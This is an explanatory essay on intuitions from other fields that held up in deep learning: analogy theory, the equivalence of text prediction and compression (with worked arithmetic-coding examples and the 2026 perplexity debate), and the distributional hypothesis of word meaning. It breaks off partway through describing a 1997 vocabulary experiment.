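# Intuitions from Other Fields That Held Up in Deep Learning

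## What does it mean for a borrowed intuition to hold up?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour is learned from data rather than written by a programmer. It produced the language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents. Many of the people who shaped the field, or commented on it from outside, came from other disciplines and brought expectations with them. A borrowed intuition is an expectation formed in another field and applied to neural networks. For example, linguists had argued since the 1950s that the words around a word reveal much of its meaning. Economists had learned to distrust a statistic once somebody has a reason to raise it, and animal trainers knew that a badly timed reward teaches the wrong trick. Some borrowed intuitions failed, and others held up well enough that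 researchers now measure them. Telling the two apart takes a little knowledge of how networks work and some care about what an analogy can establish.

### How a network learns

A neural network takes in numbers and puts out numbers, so a language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its own list of numbers. Between its input and output, the network has layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as changing negative totals to zero. It then passes the result to the next layer. What the network computes depends on its weights, and a large model has billions of them.

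Training sets the weights. It usually starts from random values, and it needs a number that measures how badly the network is doing, which researchers call the loss. For a language model, the loss is the average surprise at the next token:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(next token | the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, the loss is ln 8, or about 2.08. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the loss, and lower values are better for both. In this example the perplexity is 8, the same uncertainty as guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

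Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. For each weight, the computer works out the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight a short way in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

A toy network with a single weight shows how gradient descent works. Suppose the network multiplies its input by the weight, the input is 2, and the correct output is 6, so the weight should be 3. If the weight starts at 1, the network outputs 2, and the squared-error loss is 16 with a slope of −16. A step size of 0.05 moves the weight to 1.8 and reduces the loss to 5.76. A second step moves the weight to 2.28 and reduces the loss to about 2.07. With further steps the weight approaches 3, though nobody entered that value. A real training run adjusts billions of weights at once in the same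 way, over a very large number of steps, using a small batch of examples for each.

A network with many weights can memorise its training examples, so a low loss on them proves little. Researchers therefore measure the network on data kept out of training. The team behind GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, put loss and perplexity ahead of tests on particular tasks, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

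Held-out data can show that a model has memorised its training examples, but it usually comes from the same source as those examples, so it can miss other problems. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, discuss an imagined system that diagnoses COVID-19 from cough, fever and loss of smell. The virus mutates, those symptoms become less common among patients, and the system gets worse even though it hasn't changed. Testing it on held-out data collected before the mutation would not have revealed this problem.

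### The two stages of training a language model

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. The data needs no labels, because the text itself provides the right answer at every position. The resulting model continues documents. Given a question, it may well continue with a second question, since lists of questions are common in text.

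The second stage uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward. (Developers commonly train the model to imitate good answers first.) The model writes an answer, the answer gets a score, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For a sum or a piece of code, an automatic check can supply the score. No such check exists for whether a reply is helpful and tactful, so developers usually show people two answers, ask which is better, and train a separate network, called the reward model, to predict the choice. Its predictions then serve as the reward, and it can score far more answers than a team of people could.

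A reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one wants. The pretraining loss is also a proxy, but it is based on a recorded fact, which token came next in a document. A reward model's score is an estimate of somebody's opinion, and training pushes towards answers that raise the estimate. Economists have much to say about this arrangement. The stage after pretraining has also become more important. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report found in early 2026 that capability improvements were coming increasingly from work done after the initial training on data.

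### Why people reach for analogies

This process doesn't require anyone to know how the finished network does its job. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software. If a food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, it does so because someone programmed that feature. When a language model summarises a financial document, no one can point to the line of code that made it choose one word over another. Developers choose the general architecture, the broad kind of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms emerge from those. Amodei borrows his colleague Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Anthropic's explainer, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, also describes the strategies that models learn in training as inscrutable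 to their developers.

People who can't explain something they made often look for something similar that they do understand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers compare training with evolution because both are simple processes that produce intricate mechanisms, which someone then has to work out. The comparison is common enough that *Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay that compares biology and physics as guides to neural networks, calls it a trope and offers sourdough starters and bonsai trees as variants.

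Amodei lists other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and the developing brain. The sciences that study such systems have spent decades learning to say reliable things about the whole without a full account of the parts, and at least some of what they learned should carry over to deep learning. That is a better reason to borrow from them than a shortage of other ideas. The intuition that models are "grown" is also borrowed, but it is weak, because it fits what everybody already knew about training and it is hard to think of an experiment that would count against it.

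### Hesse's three parts of an analogy

In the 1960s, the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse developed a way of analyzing analogies that makes this weakness easy to see. Every analogy has a source, which it comes from, and a target, which people apply it to. In a remark reproduced in CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models*, Hesse says the point of an analogy is that people know more about the source than about the target, so they can extend the source and check whether the extension also holds for the target.

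Hesse sorted the properties of the source and target into three groups. The positive analogy contains the properties known to match, the negative analogy those known to differ, and the neutral analogy those not yet known to do either. (The terms "positive" and "negative" go back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of billiard balls as a model of a gas. Mass is part of the positive analogy because balls and gas molecules both have it, while colour is part of the negative analogy because only the balls have it. Whether the two behave alike in a certain kind of collision is part of the neutral analogy until a physicist finds out.

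Sound and light make a richer case, because the answers changed over time. This is roughly how things stood for a physicist in the middle of the nineteenth century:

| Part of the analogy | Sound | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Positive: known to match | Echoes, loudness, pitch | Reflections, brightness, colour |
| Negative: known to differ | Vibrates along its direction of travel | Vibrates across its direction of travel |
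| Neutral: not yet known | Needs a medium, such as air or water | Needs a medium? |

The last row was an open question in physics. Sound waves and waves on a pond need something to travel through, so physicists expected light to need a medium too, and named it the ether. As Norton recounts in *The Material Theory of Induction*, the ether fared poorly after Einstein introduced relativity, and the neutral property turned out to be negative. The row above it, the direction of vibration, has a similar history. In the seventeenth century Christiaan Huygens tried to treat light as a wave of compression, like sound, but could not make the mathematics agree, according to the writer Hugh Aldersley-Williams, quoted in Science-Education-Research's *Light travels as impulses between particles in the ether*. The direction of vibration was still an open question for Huygens, but by 1850 it was a known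 difference between light and sound. "Neutral" describes what was known at a particular date, so any fair judgement of an old expectation has to be based on what was known then.

Predictions therefore come only from the neutral part, since the positive part is already known to hold and the negative part is already known not to. But the known parts still bear on the neutral part. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) describes Hesse's example of comparing the Earth and the moon to judge whether people live on the moon. The fact that both are spheres doesn't help. The moon's lack of an atmosphere matters much more, because people need air.

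The same sorting works for comparing brains with artificial networks. Both consist of many simple connected units, and learning changes the strengths of the connections, so these properties are positive. A network can be copied exactly and run again from the same starting point but a brain cannot, so that property is negative. Whether a network stores a given piece of knowledge in one unit or spreads it over thousands was neutral when psychologists first took up the question. A borrowed intuition holds up when experiments show that a neutral property is positive, and only over the range of conditions that the experiments covered.

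### Four questions for every case

To judge a borrowed intuition, it helps to ask whether somebody stated the expectation before the evidence came in and whether it was specific enough to be wrong. It also helps to ask how researchers tested it, what numbers they got, and where it stopped holding.

Benjamin Franklin did well on the first two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* relates that in 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its passage through metals. Pointed objects attracted the laboratory fluid, but nobody knew whether they would attract lightning, and Franklin wrote: "Let the experiment be made." It matters that he drew the analogy before the result was known, because a person who already knows a result can nearly always find some field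 that seems to have predicted it. Old ideas have an advantage here, because nobody writing in the 1950s could have adjusted a theory of word meaning to fit a language model, although people may have decided much later to remember that theory and forget its rivals.

In 1785, Thomas Reid drew a vague expectation from an analogy. He noted that the other planets circle the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to suppose that living creatures inhabited them. Hardly any observation his contemporaries could make would have refuted that. Some nineteenth-century physicists drew a more specific expectation. They pictured atoms as tuning forks, so they searched the light that atoms give off for the frequency patterns of a vibrating fork. They were wrong, and quantum theory eventually explained the light quite differently, but they had known from their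 analogy exactly what to look for. In deep learning, "networks are like brains" is similarly vague, while "deleting any one unit will barely change the network's accuracy" is specific enough that an afternoon's work could refute it.

Researchers can test ideas about neural networks more easily than most scientists can test theirs. Amodei recommends the subject to neuroscientists partly because data are much easier to collect from artificial networks than from living ones. Experimenters can record every unit, change the activity of selected units and run the same input again. Anthropic, for example, strengthened a pattern that represented the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the model then kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A deliberate change like this, called an intervention, is stronger evidence than a correlation between a pattern and a topic. Experimenters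 also need a baseline, since 90 per cent accuracy is poor if blind guessing would reach 88. And they need a test that the idea could fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that analogies can become entrenched because researchers who believe in them go on to produce data that fit.

We should expect every analogy to fail somewhere, so the fourth question always has an answer, even if nobody has found it yet. For a long time physicists treated heat as a fluid. They were right that heat flows from hot places to cold ones, but wrong that the total amount stays fixed. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into work and back. An analogy can also fail when the scale changes. Engineers who tow a ship model at one hundredth of full scale cannot multiply its water resistance by a hundred to get the real ship's, because the relation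 is complicated and far from proportional, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Much of the evidence about neural networks comes from small ones, so readers should be just as careful about extrapolating it to large ones.

None of the four questions accounts for how the cases were chosen. A list of intuitions that held up is drawn up in hindsight, so its length doesn't show how often borrowing works. Measuring that would also require the failures, which are hard to find. Ratti and Zuchowski observe that scientists usually drop an unfruitful analogy without writing it up. One failure they cite is the theory that atoms are tiny vortices, which Lord Kelvin championed in the 1860s. Philosophers still discuss it largely because its supporters were famous.

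## Is predicting text the same as compressing it?

Claude Shannon founded information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages, in 1948. He measured information by how surprising an event is. Learning that an event of probability p has happened gives −log2 p bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question therefore carries 1 bit if both answers are equally likely, an event with probability one eighth carries 3 bits, and a certain event carries none.

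Shannon's source coding theorem connects surprise with the length of a file. An ideal code spends −log2 p bits on a symbol of probability p, so common symbols get short codes and rare ones get long codes. The average length is then the average surprise, which Shannon called entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log2 p

The sum runs over all possible symbols. No code can do better on average if the receiver is to recover the message exactly.

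Nobody knows the true probabilities of English text, so a real compressor has to use a model's estimates. If the true probability of each symbol is p and the model's estimate is q, the average length becomes the cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −Σ p × log2 q

Cross-entropy is never lower than entropy, and the difference is the price of the model's mistakes. It is also exactly what developers minimise in pretraining, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, point out. A language model's loss is its cross-entropy on real text, except that developers usually take natural logarithms. Two formulas convert between the units:

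bits per token = loss / ln 2

perplexity = e^loss = 2^(bits per token)

The earlier example, with a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, works out at 3 bits per token.

In 1951, Shannon applied the idea to English by asking people to guess a text letter by letter. From the number of guesses they needed, he estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. A code that ignored every pattern in the language would need about 4.75 bits per character to cover the 26 letters and the space. Shannon's estimate is lower because readers use what they know about spelling, grammar and the subject of the text to predict the next letter.

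### Coding a message by hand

A symbol with probability 0.8 has an ideal code length of 0.32 bits, but a symbol encoded on its own takes a whole number of bits. Arithmetic coding, which Richard Pasco and Jorma Rissanen developed in the 1970s, solves this by encoding the whole message as a single number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a source produces A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the message is AAAB. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. For every A it keeps the lower 80 per cent of the current interval, and for every B the upper 20 per cent.

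| Symbol | Part kept | New interval | Ideal cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lower 80% | 0 to 0.8 | 0.32 |
| A | Lower 80% | 0 to 0.64 | 0.32 |
| A | Lower 80% | 0 to 0.512 | 0.32 |
| B | Upper 20% | 0.4096 to 0.512 | 2.32 |

The final interval is 0.1024 wide, which is the probability the model assigned to the message (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2). The ideal code length is −log2 0.1024, or about 3.3 bits, compared with 4 bits for a model that assigns each symbol a probability of 1/2.

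To send the message, the coder picks a number inside the final interval that is short in binary, such as 0.4375, which is 0.0111. The receiver has the same model and retraces the steps. Since 0.4375 is below 0.8, the first symbol is A. It is also below 0.64 and below 0.512, so the next two are A, and it is above 0.4096, so the last is B. (The receiver also has to know that the message has four symbols.)

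The code 0111 has four digits, so rounding cancels the saving. But the coder rounds only once per message, and *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) puts the overhead at a couple of bits even for long sequences. A thousand symbols from this source would take about 722 bits on average, against 1,000 for the coin-flip model. A model with the two probabilities swapped would need about 1,922 and make the file longer. The coder works identically in all three cases, so the differences come only from the quality of the predictions.

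Any compressor can also be converted into a predictor. Suppose a program compresses a text ending in "mat" to 100 bits and the same text ending in "moat" to 103. If we treat a length of n bits as a probability of 2^−n, "mat" is eight times as likely as "moat". Delétang and colleagues used this method to make gzip, a common file compressor, continue half-finished images. The results were mostly noise, and the researchers note that a good compression rate doesn't guarantee good samples.

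### A theorem and a bet

The equivalence between prediction and compression is a mathematical fact rather than an analogy, and a mathematician could have confidently stated it before anyone trained a language model. The borrowed intuition is the further claim that a system that compresses better will also be more capable at other things. In Hesse's terms, this claim was the neutral part of the analogy, and people relied on it for decades without being able to test it.

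A model of English first saves bits by learning which letters are common, then spelling, then grammar. After that, it can save more only by learning harder regularities, such as what words mean, which facts are true and what a column of figures adds up to. A model that keeps improving should therefore have to learn some of them.

Ray Solomonoff gave the idea a mathematical form in 1964. He imagined a predictor that runs every possible prediction program at once and trusts short programs more, giving a program of length L bits an initial weight of 2^−L. Whatever the data, the following holds for every program q:

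bits used by Solomonoff's predictor ≤ bits used by q + length of q

If a 1,000-bit program predicts the data well, Solomonoff's predictor needs at most 1,000 more bits than that program to encode the whole sequence, even if the sequence is billions of symbols long. No computer can run this predictor, because it would have to run infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Under Rissanen's more practical principle of minimum description length, from 1978, the best model is the one that minimizes the combined length of the model's own description and the data as encoded by the model.

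Marcus Hutter, who built a theory of general intelligence on Solomonoff's predictor, backed the idea in 2006 with a cash prize for lossless compression of Wikipedia. The programmer Matt Mahoney runs a related contest, the Large Text Compression Benchmark, and has argued that compression is equivalent to general intelligence, but in *tufazip*, Tommy He (2026) calls compression of a single file a limited measure of intelligence.

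The expectation came before the evidence. It was less specific than the theorem, but it has consequences that could turn out false. If compression reflects general ability, a model trained on one kind of data should do reasonably well on another, and ranking models by compression should roughly rank them by ability.

### Text models on images and sound

Delétang and colleagues tested whether a model that learned to predict one kind of data could compress other kinds. They took a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, and cut them into pieces of 2,048 bytes. An arithmetic coder then compressed each piece using a language model's predictions. The largest model was Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights that was trained on text. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original. The three standard formats had an advantage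 because they compressed whole files.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |

Chinchilla beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech. The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 per cent of the original size for images and 16.4 per cent for speech. As a control, the researchers also tested random data, which no method can compress, and Chinchilla didn't compress it. They think it unlikely, though possible, that Chinchilla's training data included images or sound written out as text. They attribute the results to the model learning the pattern of each piece as it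 processes it, with no change to its weights.

The small network, with 3.2 million weights, compressed Wikipedia about twice as well as gzip but more than doubled the size of the images. A model can therefore compress one kind of data well without having any general ability. In this experiment only the large models, which had trained on far more varied text, could adapt.

These figures leave out the size of the model, which Rissanen would have counted. A receiver can't decode anything without the model, and at two bytes per weight Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. Including it raises the Wikipedia figure from 8.3 per cent to about 14,008 per cent, or 140 times the size of the original file. The small network's figure rises only from 17.0 to 17.7 per cent. For each amount of data there is a best model size, beyond which extra weights add more bytes than they save. A model as large as Chinchilla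 would need terabytes of data for its extra weights to save more bytes than they add.

A compressor can avoid sending its network's final weights. Tommy He's program tufazip compresses the same billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.39 megabytes, or 10.5 per cent, including everything the decoder needs. Its network has 163 million weights, which would take up about three times that space at two bytes each, but the file contains only a 4.33-megabyte starting point for the network. As it compresses, the network adjusts its weights using the text it has just encoded. The decoder repeats the same adjustments as it recovers the text, so the two copies of the network stay identical. In September 2026, tufazip was the second-best entry on Mahoney's benchmark.

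Compression contests have to count the model's size because a program could otherwise store the whole file inside itself and "compress" it to nothing. Developers guard against the same trick by measuring loss on held-out text, and they don't usually count the weights. The losses that companies publish are therefore Shannon's code length for the text, without the length Rissanen added for describing the model.

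### Does lower loss bring more ability?

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang and colleagues compared how well language models compress outside text with their average benchmark scores. Tommy He reports that they found a close correlation, and the relation was close to a straight line. Hutter and Mahoney would have hoped for this kind of result, but it is a correlation, and a developer with more money and better data can improve both compression and benchmark scores at once.

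In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that modern AI methods mostly use the intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large amount of data. He published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss, as Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Pachocki proposed that companies use it to compare models and set shared safety limits.

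OpenAI measured log-perplexity on held-out code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. That is a drop from 1.43 bits per token for GPT-3.5 to 1.10 for the last model. A third of a bit looks small for such a large change in what the models can do. One possible reason is that most tokens in code are easy to predict, so the last improvements come from the few that require real understanding, but the averages alone can't show this.

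Pachocki also expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. This forecast is checkable, although it doesn't specify the capabilities. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), complained that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. He has a point, because the bet was only that capabilities would grow as prediction improved, and people identified the specific abilities afterwards.

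### The jump in 2026

The evaluation organisation METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

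*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI also put spare computing power to use then, we would expect a sharp drop. On this account, the steep line reflects a backlog and should flatten once the backlog is gone. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is certainly true, only that others should have to beat it. The timing fits well, but a few months of data after the break aren't enough to distinguish a backlog from a lasting change of pace.

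Part of the jump could also come from how it was measured. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code favors them. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artifact, but he cautions that the amount of held-out data is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer packs more characters into each token, each token is harder to predict, and the average loss per token can rise even when the total loss over the file falls. Measuring bits per character would avoid this problem.

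Some later evidence goes against the criticism about code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. He normalised the results to remove the effect of tokenizers. Results on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and his conclusions changed little whichever one he used. None of the models were OpenAI's, but the results suggest that code is a reasonable sample.

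Broad capability indexes show no matching break, which is harder to explain. If ability simply followed compression, they should also have bent upwards in early 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on December 5 that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the extra text they may write while working on a problem. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

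### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic replied to OpenAI in December 2026 with its own loss curve. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so it can't measure what a model learns there. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures from the reply that show this clearly. The capability index in the last column combines many abilities, and higher is better.

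| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 compress text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it scores below both o1 and o3. The differences are smaller among three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

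The table does give the bet some support. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 heavily to reason through problems before answering, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 answer directly. Of the two that answer directly, the better compressor is also the more capable model, by 10 points. Lower loss seems to improve ability when the later training is similar, but later training can add more ability than the difference in loss does. Mowshowitz similarly attributes OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 almost entirely to training after pretraining and the shift towards reasoning, because loss barely changed over those nearly three years.

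Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its pretraining loss and release date. Together, these accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. But at a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent (uncertainty range 35 to 75 per cent) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best models with public weights improved. Roughly half of the progress therefore did not show up as better compression. Ivanov warns that this may not hold for the leading companies' private models, or in a world where companies had agreed to a limit on loss.

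Kaplan's objections concern such a limit. It would miss the gains from reinforcement learning, and companies could shift the number by changing how they train or format the test. It could also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier kind of progress. Ivanov gives an extreme example of how much the number can change without any loss of ability. A model that never outputs the letter Z could still be brilliant, but it has infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

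Loss and accuracy can disagree in less contrived cases too, because loss also depends on how confident a model is when it is wrong. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. One gives its preferred answer a probability of 60 per cent each time and is right on six questions, so its perplexity is about 1.96. The other is 99.9 per cent sure each time and is right on eight. It is more accurate, but its two confident mistakes raise its perplexity to about 3.98. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives the general result that a more confident model has lower perplexity only if its accuracy is also sufficiently higher.

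### Information that a network cannot reach

A text can contain information that a network can't learn from it. In Shannon's theory, the information is there if a receiver can recover the message exactly, however much work that takes.

The difference shows when models are trained on compressed text. In *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024), Brian Lester and colleagues compressed text with a small language model and an arithmetic coder, then trained other models on the output, which could make training more efficient by fitting more information into each token. The models could not readily learn from the compressed text, although a decoder could have restored every word.

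The example of AAAB suggests why. Its code was 0111, but no digit stands for a particular letter. To decode it, one has to know the probabilities and repeat the interval arithmetic from the beginning. Networks also learn by finding patterns, and a good compressor removes every pattern it can find, so its output looks random. Lester and colleagues got better results when they cut the text into blocks that each compressed to the same number of bits and restarted the coder for every block. Even then, their models predicted text less well than models of the same size trained on ordinary tokens.

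Ordinary tokenization is also a mild form of compression, since a single token can stand for a whole word without any loss of information. Delétang and colleagues compared networks that read single characters with networks that read from a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. For a network of 200,000 weights, the larger vocabulary reduced the compressed size of Wikipedia from 22.9 to 19.3 per cent of its original size. For a network of 38 million weights, it raised the compressed size from 6.4 to 9.0 per cent.

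In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Wilson and colleagues (2026) try to repair the theory by measuring information relative to a learner with limited computing power. They start with results of classical theory that fit poorly with practice, such as that a fixed calculation on existing data cannot create information and that the order of the data doesn't matter. Both results assume an observer with unlimited computing power. A table of logarithms gives such an observer no information beyond the rule that generated it, but it can save everyone else a lot of calculation.

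They split what a limited learner sees into two parts. "Epiplexity" is the structure the learner can extract, and the rest looks random to the learner, even if a short program produced it. The output of a pseudorandom number generator falls almost entirely in the second part, and arithmetic-coded text probably does too for the networks that failed to learn from it. They also give practical ways to estimate epiplexity, and report that the estimates differ between data sources, track performance on later tasks, and point to changes in the data that help models handle unfamiliar conditions.

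A measure like this would be valuable because the choice of data matters so much. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on benchmarks because loss on any fixed text would have favoured models trained on similar text. At their largest scale, the newer data reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Entropy is little help in choosing data, because a file of random characters has higher entropy than the text of any encyclopedia.

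## Can word meaning be learned from the words nearby?

The distributional hypothesis is the idea that words with similar meanings tend to appear near similar words. Suppose a reader meets an invented word in three sentences, "The blick needs feeding twice a day", "We took the blick to the vet" and "Their blick sleeps on the sofa". The reader can tell that a blick is a pet, though nobody has defined the word or pointed at one. A language model trained only on text is a demanding test of the hypothesis, because it has only the surrounding words to learn from.

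### Harris and Firth

The American linguist Zellig Harris wanted to describe languages without appealing to meaning, which is hard to observe. He defined a word's distribution as all the environments in which it occurs, and used distributions to measure meaning. In his 1954 example, quoted in Lenci and Sahlgren's *Distributional Semantics*, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" have almost identical environments, so they are synonyms. "Oculist" and "lawyer" share only some environments, and Harris expected the difference in meaning to correspond roughly to the difference in environments. He knew the rule had exceptions. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) repeats his remark that "bumped into a pole" can describe a minor accident or a chance meeting with an East European.

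The field's slogan, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!", comes from the British linguist Firth (1957), writing in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*. His example was "ass", which often turns up in phrases such as "you silly ass". But Firth counted a word's usual neighbours as only one part of its meaning. They are enough to distinguish "cow" from "tigress", since people milk cows and cows give milk. He warned readers not to confuse these neighbours with a word's context, by which he meant the whole situation of use, including the people taking part, what they say and do, the objects around them and the effect of the words. His student T. F. Mitchell studied buying and selling in Libyan markets this way, and treated the traders' origins, occupations and attitudes as part of the context.

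Harris looked for meaning in the relations among linguistic forms, while Firth also looked at what was happening when people spoke. Brunila and LaViolette observe that language model researchers mostly follow Harris's approach but quote Firth.

The hypothesis has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, the words around a word only need to correlate with its meaning, so that they reveal which other words have similar meanings. In the strong version, they are enough for meaning itself. Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, defends a position in between. He argues that distributions account fully for linguistic meaning, by which he means the differences between words within a language. French "mouton" and English "sheep" can refer to the same animal, but "mouton" also covers the meat, for which English has a separate word. Someone who had never seen a sheep could learn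 this from text. Lenci (2008), in *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research*, describes how the psychologists George Miller and Walter Charles applied the idea to the mind. They proposed that people form their own idea of a word by generalising over the contexts in which they meet it.

The weak claim was specific enough to test. If it holds, a machine that only records the words near each word should be able to identify synonyms.

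### Turning neighbours into numbers

Synonyms share neighbours but rarely appear side by side, since a writer who has just used "overweight" has little need for "corpulent". A program that pairs words occurring together will match "wolf" with "hungry", while one that pairs words with shared neighbours will match "hungry" with "thirsty", because both can follow "the wolf is".

Raw counts of neighbours are misleading because very common words occur near everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

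PMI = log2 [ p(word and neighbour) / (p(word) × p(neighbour)) ]

Suppose a text yields 10,000 pairs of a word and a neighbour. "Coffee" is the word in 100 of them, "cup" is the neighbour in 200, and 20 pairs contain both. If the two were unrelated, we would expect 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 such pairs. The actual count is ten times that, so the PMI is log2 10, or about 3.3. In Shannon's terms, "cup" is 3.3 bits less surprising next to "coffee" than it is overall. A pair that occurs as often as chance predicts has a PMI of 0, and one that occurs less often has a negative PMI. Researchers often replace negative values with 0, partly because a pair that never occurs would otherwise have a PMI of minus infinity.

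Lenci (2017), in *Distributional Models of Word Meaning*, works through a small example with four nouns and the verbs found near them. "Get" is the most frequent neighbour of all four nouns, but its weight falls to 0 for three of them and 0.26 for "lion". These are the weights of the other verbs:

| | buy | drive | park | ride | eat | live | bite | tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bike | 0.50 | 0 | 1.09 | 1.79 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
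| car | 0.80 | 1.56 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.01 | 1.65 | 0 | 2.16 |
| lion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.01 | 2.75 | 0 |

Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that gives the word a position in space. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if the words have no weighted neighbours in common. "Bike" and "car" score 0.16, "dog" and "lion" score 0.17, and every pairing of a vehicle with an animal scores 0, even though nobody supplied these categories.

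### A vocabulary test for a program

In 1997, Landauer and Dumais gave a program of this kind a vocabulary test designed for adults. They took up to 2,000 characters from each of 30,473 articles in an encyclopedia for young students, about 4.6 million words in all. The program counted how often each word appeared in each article, ignoring word order. It then weighted the counts and compressed each word's 30,473 numbers to about 300.

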